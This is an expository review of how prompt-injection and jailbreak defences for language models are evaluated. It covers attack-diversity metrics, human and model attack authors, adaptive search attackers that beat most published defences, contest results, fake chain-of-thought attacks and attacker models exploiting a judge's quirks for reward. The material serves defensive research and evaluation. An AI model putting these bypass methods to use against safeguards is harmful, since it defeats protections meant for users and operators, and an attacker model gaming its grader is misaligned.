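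Later researchers changed what the training rewards. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an author model to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, so it keeps using several good attacks instead of only the best one. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) applies a related method and also trains a model to write attacks in Turkish. Variety can still decline when the target is learning too. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that author models trained this way lost 37% to 39% of their variety while their success rate rose.

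*RedTopic* (2025) compared existing red-teaming methods and found that those with higher success rates covered a narrower range of topics. But variety in words and sentences had no clear relationship with success.

### Measuring variety

Researchers often measure variety by how many words and phrases the attacks share. Self-BLEU, the measure that Perez and colleagues used, compares each attack with the others and gives a high score when they overlap. It is easy to calculate, but it may not detect when two attacks use the same tactic in different words. An author model can also lower the overlap by adding irrelevant text, which is why Beutel and colleagues penalised long attacks.

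A second approach converts each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and measures how far apart the embeddings are. This catches paraphrases that word counts miss. But requests for a satirical newspaper column on two different subjects may be far apart even though the tactic is the same. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that varied embeddings do not guarantee varied attack styles or kinds of harm. In practice, Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attacks seemed highly varied by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

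Counting tactics is closer to what a tester wants to know, because the expected success rate depends on the share of attacks in each family. But a simple count treats a tactic used once the same as one used 900 times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compared two settings of an automated method. The more aggressive setting produced 24 clusters of successful requests and the other produced 14, partly because the aggressive setting had more successes to sort. However, its requests were also more concentrated on medical and health themes.

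The effective number of tactics takes the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which Tava also reports for attack strategies. The effective number is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 prompts, with 900 using one tactic and 10 using each of ten others. The corpus has 11 tactics, but the effective number is about 1.7. If the prompts were spread evenly across the tactics, the effective number would be 11.

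This measure depends heavily on how the tester defines a tactic. If someone divided the dominant tactic into nine equal subtypes of 100 prompts each, the effective number would rise from 1.7 to about 12.6 with no change to the prompts. No standard list of tactics exists to prevent this. *SoK* (2026), which maps the possible forms of prompt injection, notes that nearly all of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified in competition entries concern how the text is constructed. Two attacks constructed the same way but put in different places, such as an email and a tool description, would count as one tactic.

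A high effective number also doesn't mean that an attack set is useful. In the earlier example, the model author's shares of 80%, 15% and 5% give an effective number of 1.8, and the human's more even shares give 3.0. If the model author instead put 80% of its attacks in the unusual family and 5% in the familiar one, its effective number would still be 1.8, but its expected success rate against target A would rise from 5.1% to 33.6%. A tester needs to know which tactics dominate as well as how evenly the author uses them.

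### How people write attacks

The best-documented early set of human-written attacks comes from Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. The researchers suggested some topics but let the workers choose their own, and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject per attack.

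The resulting set was large but uneven. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, changing the group to be insulted and the first letter of the insulting term. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Ganguli and colleagues think this encouraged them to use templates. Fatigue might have a similar effect, although concern about long sessions has focused more on the distress that harmful material can cause.

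Reviewers labelled 1,000 attacks by subject. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were less common. The researchers also found 916 attempts to obtain personal information and a small cluster of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation.

Hundreds of people wrote almost 39,000 attacks, but some kinds of attack were missing. The researchers found no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data had included code. When they tested the models themselves, asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well. That tactic later became familiar, but it did not appear in the released data. The researchers suggest that a wider group of experts, or instructions that mentioned code, might have filled some of the gaps.

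*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human authors and 190 automated. Instructions for people usually begin with an objective and often list forbidden actions. Instructions for models usually assign a role, often tell the model to ignore ethical limits, and specify the format of its output. Differences between the attacks that people and models write may therefore come partly from their instructions.

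Feffer and colleagues gave one author model 45 versions of instructions based on five real human exercises, and used the resulting attacks on five targets. When the instructions included examples of attacks, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Each original exercise either had a given feature or lacked it, so other differences between the five exercises may explain some of the gaps.

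The researchers varied how specifically they described the harm. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with a broad description, 16.1% with a more specific one and 17.3% with the most specific. The rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell as the description became more specific. Models wrote the attacks, so the experiment does not show how much the same changes would affect attacks written by people.

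Professional red-teamers also work from assumptions about what users will do. In interviews with 15 of them, *Organization Matters* (2025) found that few used research on users to decide which harms to test. Their attacks may therefore reflect the team's own experience more than how users behave.

### Widening the range of model authors

Personas are a popular way to make one model write like many different people. AutoRed uses them instead of a starting list of requests, because methods that rewrite such a list tend to produce requests similar to the originals. On an embedding-based measure of variety, its Hard and Medium sets scored 0.83 and 0.80, while five other automated methods scored between 0.29 and 0.67.

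Diao and colleagues also compared AutoRed with four sets that they label as human red teaming. Against eight large models, AutoRed's Hard requests succeeded between 44% and 84% of the time, while none of the human sets exceeded 8% against any model. This is weak evidence that the model wrote better attacks than people did, because AutoRed's requests had passed a filter for likely success and the human sets appear to consist largely of undisguised requests. When asked whether a request might lead to unsafe output, the eight models recognised at least 76% of the requests in every human set, but only 8% to 70% of those in AutoRed's Hard set. Some of AutoRed's requests may also have gone unrecognised because they were not very harmful. The variety comparison left out the human sets, so the study cannot show whether AutoRed's requests were more varied.

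In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested personas more directly. They started with RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites harmful requests using lists of risk categories and attack styles, and added a persona to each rewriting instruction. Some personas were red-teaming experts and others were ordinary AI users. The researchers wrote two of each by hand and also had a model generate new ones to suit each request. The table shows averages across the six GPT, Gemini and Qwen models they tested. Success is the share of attempted attacks that worked, and variety is higher when the attacks share fewer words.

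| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts generated for each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Users generated for each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Using the same expert persona throughout raised the attacks' success rate but slightly reduced their variety, while generated experts improved both. Generated users gave the most variety but only a small gain in success. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives and skills make an attack more effective, while details such as age, job and family change its setting and vocabulary. Variety was measured by shared words, so an old tactic in new vocabulary would score as more varied, and the scores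 may overstate how much the personas changed the attacks. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the personas could be stereotyped and did not capture the full range of human experience.

Eleven practitioners then wrote their own personas. Ten included themselves, usually with hobbies and personal background, while invented characters tended to have expert skills. Participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful material when writing as themselves than as invented characters, and one described pulling back because writing "I" felt too close. All 11 were surprised by some of the attacks the model produced from their personas, including directions they said they would not have considered. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) also combines human and model authors, using a model to expand human-written prompts for testing image generators.

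### Language, culture and specialist knowledge

The strongest argument for human authors is that they may know things a model does not. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, argues that red teaming needs human judgement, cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) states that automated authors lack the cultural norms and idioms needed to write realistic attacks in languages with little training data, but it cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it.

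In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) machine-translated successful English jailbreak conversations into four African languages and replayed them. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation. Across those languages and English, the share of conversations that produced harmful replies rose from 59.8% to 75.8%.

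| Language | Automated | Human | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |

The success rate rose by 15.3 points in English, where no translation was needed, which casts doubt on Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor. The human authors could respond to each reply, while the automated conversations followed a fixed script, and that may explain much of the gain in every language. Success rates also differed widely between individual authors, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu, and the Kiswahili result came from a single person.

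Model authors have trouble with some languages. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) had its author model write in English and translated the messages in both directions, because the model wrote less well in other languages. This method tests whether a target is weaker in another language, but the author model still devises the attacks in English.

Translation is even less adequate when the harm depends on local events. For disinformation, *Anecdoctoring* (2025) builds attacks from fact checks published in different places, which gives the model author local material that translation would not supply. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) likewise argued that multilingual testing is not the same as multicultural testing.

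Human authors also do not necessarily have the specialist knowledge that some attacks require. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) had three clinicians prepare 1,500 medical scenarios covering problems such as clinical errors and breaches of privacy, then altered scenarios to make them more adversarial. A general crowd would struggle to do this. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could even judge replies about weapons or chemistry. Yet none of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models.

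People also disagree about what counts as harm. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate the success of attacks that their authors had already rated. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the four raters was 0.32, or 0.49 when the ratings were simplified to success or failure. Authors with different ideas of harm will choose different goals, so a small or uniform team may miss harms that others would consider obvious.

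### Are people creative and models repetitive?

Perez and colleagues compared their model's questions with 2,598 questions written by paid human adversaries. Reinforcement learning with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model produced questions about as varied as the human ones and about as successful at provoking offensive replies. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest model method and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. The model was less direct than the people and more often provoked offensive replies with inoffensive questions.

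Repetition therefore seems to depend more on incentives than on whether the author is human. Beutel and colleagues found that the same kind of model wrote the most varied attacks when it was only prompted and the least varied when it was trained for success alone. The crowdworkers who reused templates were also responding to a reward, since they were paid per task. The prompted model's variety was of little use because only 1% of its attacks worked, and it is harder for any author to find many different attacks that succeed.

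Automation can also help people carry out creative attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that attackers who used automation in a series of AI security challenges had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for those who worked manually. For some techniques usually associated with human creativity, the advantage was 37.1 percentage points. Only 3% to 5% of users automated their attacks, and they may already have been more skilled. Automation may also have only repeated a person's idea faster, so the result does not show that models are more inventive.

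Comparisons of variety often set one model against a crowd of people. The crowd has an advantage because its members have different knowledge and habits, even if each repeats a few favourite tactics. Nasr and colleagues note that entrants in open competitions range from highly skilled to inexperienced and that some submit the same attack repeatedly. A single model sampled thousands of times is closer to one prolific author. Personas increased the model's variety, which suggests that some of the apparent difference between people and models is a difference between many authors and one.

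## What the author knows about the defence

Two authors with the same range of attacks can still get different results if one knows more about the target. Testers tell a blind author nothing about the defences and tell an informed author how they work. A blind author cannot tailor attacks to make the defence look good, but is more likely than an informed author to miss its worst flaw.

### Why keep authors blind?

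Builders know which attacks their own defence handles well, so they have a great deal of control over a test's result. In the earlier invented example, target A fails against 2% of familiar attacks, 10% of less familiar ones and 40% of unusual ones. A builder whose attack set is 95% familiar, 3% less familiar and 2% unusual would report an attack success rate of 3.0%. Someone with the same knowledge who wanted to break the target would write only unusual attacks and report 40%. An author who knows the defence can therefore aim for a low or high rate, depending on their motives, while a blind author cannot aim for either.

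*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge attacks that builders write against their own defence. The system plants decoy tools and fake credentials around an agent and raises an alarm if the agent touches them. Its builders wrote 48 attacks meant to avoid the alarm. Some were for an attacker who knew only that some defence existed, some for one who knew the decoys' names, and some for one who knew everything about the system. With translations and repeats, this made 1,728 runs on four models. On the two commercial models, the alarm caught every successful attack, but only 43 attacks succeeded, all on GPT-4o-mini, so this was a much smaller test of the alarm than the number of runs suggests. On the two open models, the alarm missed 7 of 41 successful attacks. Nothing suggests that Rassul and Rashid went easy on their system, but readers cannot tell from the figures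 how hard they tried to beat it.

Defences are also easier to compare when the attack writers had no particular defence in mind, since a tester can use the same attacks against several without singling one out. Many real attackers know little or nothing about the defence they face, because companies rarely publish the filters around their products.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security practice has long favoured assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Designs are hard to keep secret because many people work on them, and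 a leaked design takes longer to replace than a leaked key.

Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models by assuming an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the defence's strength rather than the attacker's limits. Most defences for language models have no obvious equivalent of a key. A filter or a specially trained model behaves the same way for everyone who queries it, and an attacker who learns its weaknesses can keep using them until the developer retrains it.

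A few defences do rely on a secret. MELON, which runs the model a second time with a dummy request, implicitly assumes that attackers do not know the request. An operator could change it after a leak, much like a key, but this would help only if attackers needed its exact wording. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests for reliance on secrecy in the defence of the same name, which alters a model's internal activity to suppress injected instructions. The test gives attackers more and more information, ending with the exact adjustment that the defence makes. If the defence weakens sharply at some step, its strength depended on keeping that step's information secret.

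In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) accept that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to its effect on who looks for flaws. In their mathematical model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and some report the flaws they find while others exploit them. Secretive systems take more effort to examine, and malicious hackers are more willing to make that effort because they tend to expect larger rewards. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a secretive system than in an open one. The result requires at least some well-meaning hackers to be able to examine open systems without effort, and it assumes that owners can fix reported flaws. That last assumption fits prompt injection poorly, since retraining a model against one attack may leave related attacks working. Still,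 a developer who hides the design from a friendly red team makes the search harder for the people who would report what they found.

A tester who wants to estimate the worst-case attack success rate needs an author who knows the defence well. To estimate the rate under likely attackers, the tester needs authors who know about as much as those attackers do. Attackers may know nearly everything about a defence with a published paper and code, but if the defence is a company's private filter, they may know only what an outsider can learn by using the product.

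### Existence, design and responses

An author may not know that a defence exists, how it is designed or how the target responds. Researchers often call an attack "adaptive" without distinguishing between these kinds of knowledge. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers have used the word for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target. It calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

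Whether an author is informed is separate from whether their attacks are adaptive. Rassul and Rashid call their attacks adaptive, but the same 48 attacks went to every model, so even the fully informed attacks were static. A blind author who sees the target's replies can write adaptive attacks, and may also work out that a defence exists. For example, a standard refusal message strongly suggests that a filter is present.

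The most limited test uses attack authors who are blind in all three ways. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites each prompt according to a rule before it reaches the model. The paper distinguishes attackers who do not know about the defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the exact rule. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so they cover only the first group, and the paper states that it does not claim robustness against attackers who know the rule. Many evaluations that replay an old benchmark have the same limitation but do not state it.

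An author who wrote before the target existed could not have known its defences. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They take this as a sign that human red teaming may be close to its limit. But the figure comes from saved attacks, and a person writing new ones against the current models might do better. In their own test, cooperating model attackers revised their attacks against the live target, and Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, failed in 34% of scenarios. The goals in that test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

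Attack writers also differ in how much they know about a defence. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) observes that published attack sets cannot test a defence against someone who knows how it works, because their writers lacked that knowledge. The researchers therefore briefed an outside model, GLM 5.2, on what the defence did, where it applied and how it had performed. The model ran 222 probes in two rounds and saw the target's answers with and without the defence. It had more information than most attack writers, but the researchers did not explain the defence's internal mechanism, which might be the most important part of the design, so the model could not aim any probes at it.

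Some tests give the attacker both knowledge of the defence and feedback on attacks. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacker received a written description of the defence, a summary of its visible behaviour (such as which actions it had blocked), and 200 evaluations for each case. A test like this may find serious flaws, but it cannot show how much the description helped the attacker and how much the feedback did.

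The table compares several authors, including two from the work of Nasr and colleagues.

| Author | Knows a defence exists | Knows its design | Sees responses during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks in *AlcaTRAz* | No | No | No |
| Contest participants, Nasr and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Briefed model in *Semantic Overlays* | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fully informed attacks, Rassul and Rashid | Yes | Yes | No |
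| Reinforcement-learning attacker, Nasr and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Twelve defences and their original results

Nasr and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that developers test their defences too gently. The 14 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released the paper in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. They examined three protective prompts, three specially trained models, four filters and two defences that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of these 12 defences had seemed nearly unbeatable in the papers that introduced them.

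For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a model without safety training that they trained further on its own results. It had 32 separate sessions of five attempts for each test case, and it received the target's output and a score after each attempt. They also gave it the method section of the paper describing the defence, which made it an informed author. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an automatically optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful output. It also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, another training method, and Data Sentinel, a detector with a hidden test. They did not run this attacker without the method sections, so the results do not show how much those sections helped.

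The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read earlier attempts, the target's responses and a score, then proposed revised attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers compared it with a single static attack template from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows the share of about 80 scenarios in which each succeeded.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
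|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The contrast between static and search results was most striking for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the static benchmark, but search reached 96%. Adding Spotlighting, a protective prompt, to the same model reduced the static rate to 1%, while search reached 99%. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time, so the 1% static rate was mostly due to the trained model rather than the prompt.

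On GPT-5 Mini, the static template never succeeded, even without an added defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. With search, Spotlighting was associated with a fall in the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, while PromptGuard made no difference.

The paper's headline result, success above 90% against most defences, also depends on the target model. Across the seven added defences and four models, search reached 90% in 14 of 28 combinations, none of which involved GPT-5 Mini or PIGuard. PIGuard was relatively strong, but it reduced the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect more parallel attempts to break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

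Later papers sometimes attribute all these results to informed attackers. Rassul and Rashid describe an attacker "aware of which defense is deployed", and *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with its own search attacker, lists the results under attacks with full knowledge. That description fits the reinforcement-learning attacker, but not the people in the human contest or the search attacker in its first run against MELON, when it had no explicit knowledge of the defence.

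### A contest with blind participants

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote indirect prompt injections. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, see whether an attack had worked and try again. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that defences might be present.

The contest organisers picked one scenario for each of five defences and ran it with and without the defence. Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

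The paired runs are less informative about how much each defence helped. In 17 of 30 pairings of a model and a defence, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. The share was smaller in 10 pairings and the same in 3. With the Protect AI filter, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. MELON was the main exception. Rates were lower with it for five of six models, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

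Most of these defences probably didn't make the models easier to attack. Participants may have reused attacks from one challenge in the other, or stronger participants may have made more of the submissions in some challenges. The scoring could also have distorted the success rates. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The share of submissions that succeed therefore depends on both how hard it was to find a working attack and how many people went on to shorten it.

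Nasr and colleagues also compared the participants with their search attacker on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. These covered all the defences they had tested on AgentDojo, each with several models. The participants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search attacker in 69%. However, a scenario counted as a human success if anyone beat it, and up to about 500 people may have tried, whereas the search attacker had a single run of up to 800 queries. Its results varied considerably between runs, so several independent runs would probably have raised its score.

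The gap was much smaller for individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attacker, and the other two did worse than the search attacker. Individuals also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the defence either. The search attacker sometimes had more information than the participants, including the filters' confidence scores, yet it succeeded in fewer scenarios than the crowd. A specially trained model has since outperformed human red-teamers in another set of scenarios. The contest shows that keeping a defence secret offers little protection when many people can experiment with it. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to give human attackers details of any defences, because the success of uninformed participants does not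 show how much more an informed group would find.

### How much does knowing the design help?

The paper's most direct test is the search attack on MELON, whose success rate rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence's paper and code. A blind test would therefore have shown the attack failing 24% of the time, almost five times the 5% failure rate of an informed attacker.

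The static template had succeeded 23% of the time against the same defence and model, Llama 3.3 70B. Blind search raised the rate by 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the design added another 19. Blind search also had a much larger budget than the template, so the first gain does not measure the effect of feedback alone. Still, most of the improvement came before the attacker knew anything about MELON. The 19-point gain amounts to about 15 of 80 scenarios, and since search results vary between runs, a repeat might produce a somewhat different gap. Knowledge should also matter more than usual against MELON, because the defence relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

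In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber (2026) varied the attackers' information more finely. They tested a filter that compares each request with a list of things a particular agent is meant to do. They used six language models as attackers and gave them one of three levels of information: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure behind the filter, or the full list of permitted requests. The full list helped attackers most, while knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to those who already knew the filter was there.

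This result suggests that testers should ask which facts an author knows, since some technical details may be useless and others may reveal exactly what the filter will accept. Even with the list, fewer than 15% of attacks by the most capable model got through, and fewer than 10% did in the other conditions. However, the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of first attempts, so their failures may partly reflect their own safety training. An informed author that does not refuse might get more attacks through. All the attackers knew about the filter, so the experiment has no fully blind condition. Pal and colleagues consider it fairly unlikely that a real attacker would obtain the list.

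Feedback can help an attacker more than a description of the defence. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested a defence for medical systems in which several language models discuss a patient's case. The defence checks whether the patient's symptoms and test results support each clinical judgement in the record. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. Attackers who did not know about it but rewrote their text after each answer succeeded in 27% to 35%. Rewriting also gave them more tries, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a test with only informed attacks would have been misleading.

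*VeriGrey* (2026) also found that a defence appeared less useful when the attacker had richer feedback. The study compared an attacker with a partial view inside the agent to one with only an outside view. Adding a protective prompt that repeats the user's request cut the success rate of the attacker with the outside view from 41.2% to 17.4%, but cut the other attacker's rate only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tester using the weaker attacker would have concluded that the prompt was a strong defence. The two attackers also searched in different ways, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

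Seeing more detailed responses from the target does not always help an attacker much. Kurakin and colleagues tested an attacking model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without access to the target's private reasoning. With access, the number of scenarios it broke within 150 queries rose from 27 to 39 out of 100 against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0 to 8 against Gemini 4 Argon. Against two older models, it rose by only two. A test that exposes this reasoning may overstate how often attackers would succeed against a deployed product that hides it.

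With enough queries, an author who has not been told how a defence works may still be able to break it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 500-round campaigns by an automated attacker that could see only the target's outputs. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour lasted between 247 and 277 rounds before failing badly. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported that the defences held. With a filter that checked the output for protected information, there were no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but an attacker who knew the filter's rules might still find a way around it.

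### What a general-purpose model already knows

A language model that writes attacks always has some information about defences, because its training data include published attacks and descriptions of published defences. It might identify a well-known defence from the target's responses and draw on methods that have beaten it before. Its training data will not normally include a company's private filter rules or anything developed after the training cutoff.

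Published knowledge is very useful against many defences. Nasr and colleagues looked over the attacks that their search method produced and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. The attacker still succeeded in most scenarios because it could keep trying known ideas and adjust them to the target.

Kurakin and colleagues tested how much a prepared stock of strategies helps attackers. They built the stock from successful attacks on an older Gemini model and gave it to two attackers of different ability, both targeting Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another condition, the attackers began with no stock but could save what worked in one scenario and reuse it in later ones. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios the attackers broke within 150 queries.

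| Attacker | No stock | Prepared stock | No stock at first, but saves what works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The prepared strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed that of the stronger one, Gemini 4 Argon, which may already have known them or been able to work them out. Both attackers gained much more from learning what worked against this target. A capable model writing attacks may therefore benefit more from information about the target than from another list of known attacks.

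The saved strategies make the success rate harder to interpret, because results in later scenarios depend on what the attacker learned in earlier ones. The same scenarios in a different order might give a different result. The 95% rate applies to an author who has had time to study the target, while the 65% is closer to the rate for one who starts afresh in each scenario.

A tester can easily supply some of the knowledge a model lacks by giving it a description of the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with the method sections. Human authors can read the same description. These experiments did not test both humans and models with and without it, so they cannot show whether a human expert or a capable model would make better use of a private design.

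## When a model is trained on attacks from the author that tests it

Developers often make a model more robust through adversarial training, in which they show it many attacks and reward it for resisting them. If one author writes both the training attacks and the test, the model has already been trained on that author's usual tactics, phrasing and goals. Its measured robustness therefore rises faster against that author than against other people or models.

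Suppose the developer of target A in the earlier invented example trains it on the model author's attacks, most of which are familiar. Because very few of the training attacks are unusual, A's failure rate might fall from 2% to 0.2% on familiar attacks, from 10% to 4% on less familiar ones and from 40% to 36% on unusual ones.

| Author of the test | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
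|---|---|---|
| Model author, who also wrote the training attacks | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Human author | 15.8% | 12.1% |

The developer could truthfully report that training had halved the attack success rate, although the success rate for the human author's attacks fell by only about a quarter. The real gap could be wider, because a target model can also learn how one author words the attacks within a family.

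Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, observed this with a small model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. They trained it to resist a fixed set of attacks, and it soon gave almost no harmful replies to them. But on four other tests made up of disguised harmful requests, attacks still succeeded between 24% and 70% of the time, down from between 48% and 99% before the training. The result on the training attacks therefore overstated how well the model resisted other attacks.

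### Indirect overlap

A developer can train a model on the test author's attacks without meaning to, because published attack sets may end up in the text used to train later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists publicly available internet data among the model's training sources. One of the tests that Wallace and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 was TensorTrust, a set of attacks that players of an online game wrote and researchers published by 2024. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained on TensorTrust on purpose, and its data filters may have removed it. Still, a good score on an old public set could partly reflect having seen the attacks in training, even when people wrote them.

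The attacking model may also be closely related to the target. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. Models from one developer probably share a lot of training data, so they may have the same gaps. If a tactic falls in a shared gap, the attacker will not generate it and the test will not reveal the target's weakness.

Being related to the target could also help the attacker. GPT-Red's "fake chain-of-thought" attacks imitate the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's text for its own. A related model may be especially good at this imitation, although Wallace and colleagues note that another research group discovered the same kind of attack independently. Wallace and colleagues did not test an attacker built on another company's model, so their experiments cannot show whether the relationship raises or lowers the success rate.

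Training and testing can also overlap by sharing a judge, in which case the target may learn to satisfy that judge without becoming safer. Some attacking models trained by Wallace and colleagues found ambiguous cases in which the scoring program would fail almost any sensible reply. A target trained on those cases would mostly learn the program's quirks. For its tests of GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, OpenAI improved the grading of direct injections to remove ambiguity and make the judge harder to exploit.

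### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI built GPT-Red both to write training attacks for new models and to measure how well those models resist attacks. The training method is self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve by competing with each other.

Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The training system picks a defender, a goal for the attacker and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. The system then inserts the final version and lets the defender continue the task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's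 task. Training then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

Without validity checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as how a search tool works. Programs and language models therefore reject attacks that break the rules of the scenario, and rejected attacks receive no reward. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, as well as requests merely to translate forbidden material that the prompt already contains.

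These checks make the attacks more realistic, but they also limit what GPT-Red learns to write. For example, it always controls a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. Neither the training nor any test that follows the same rules would cover an attacker who could plant text in two places at once.

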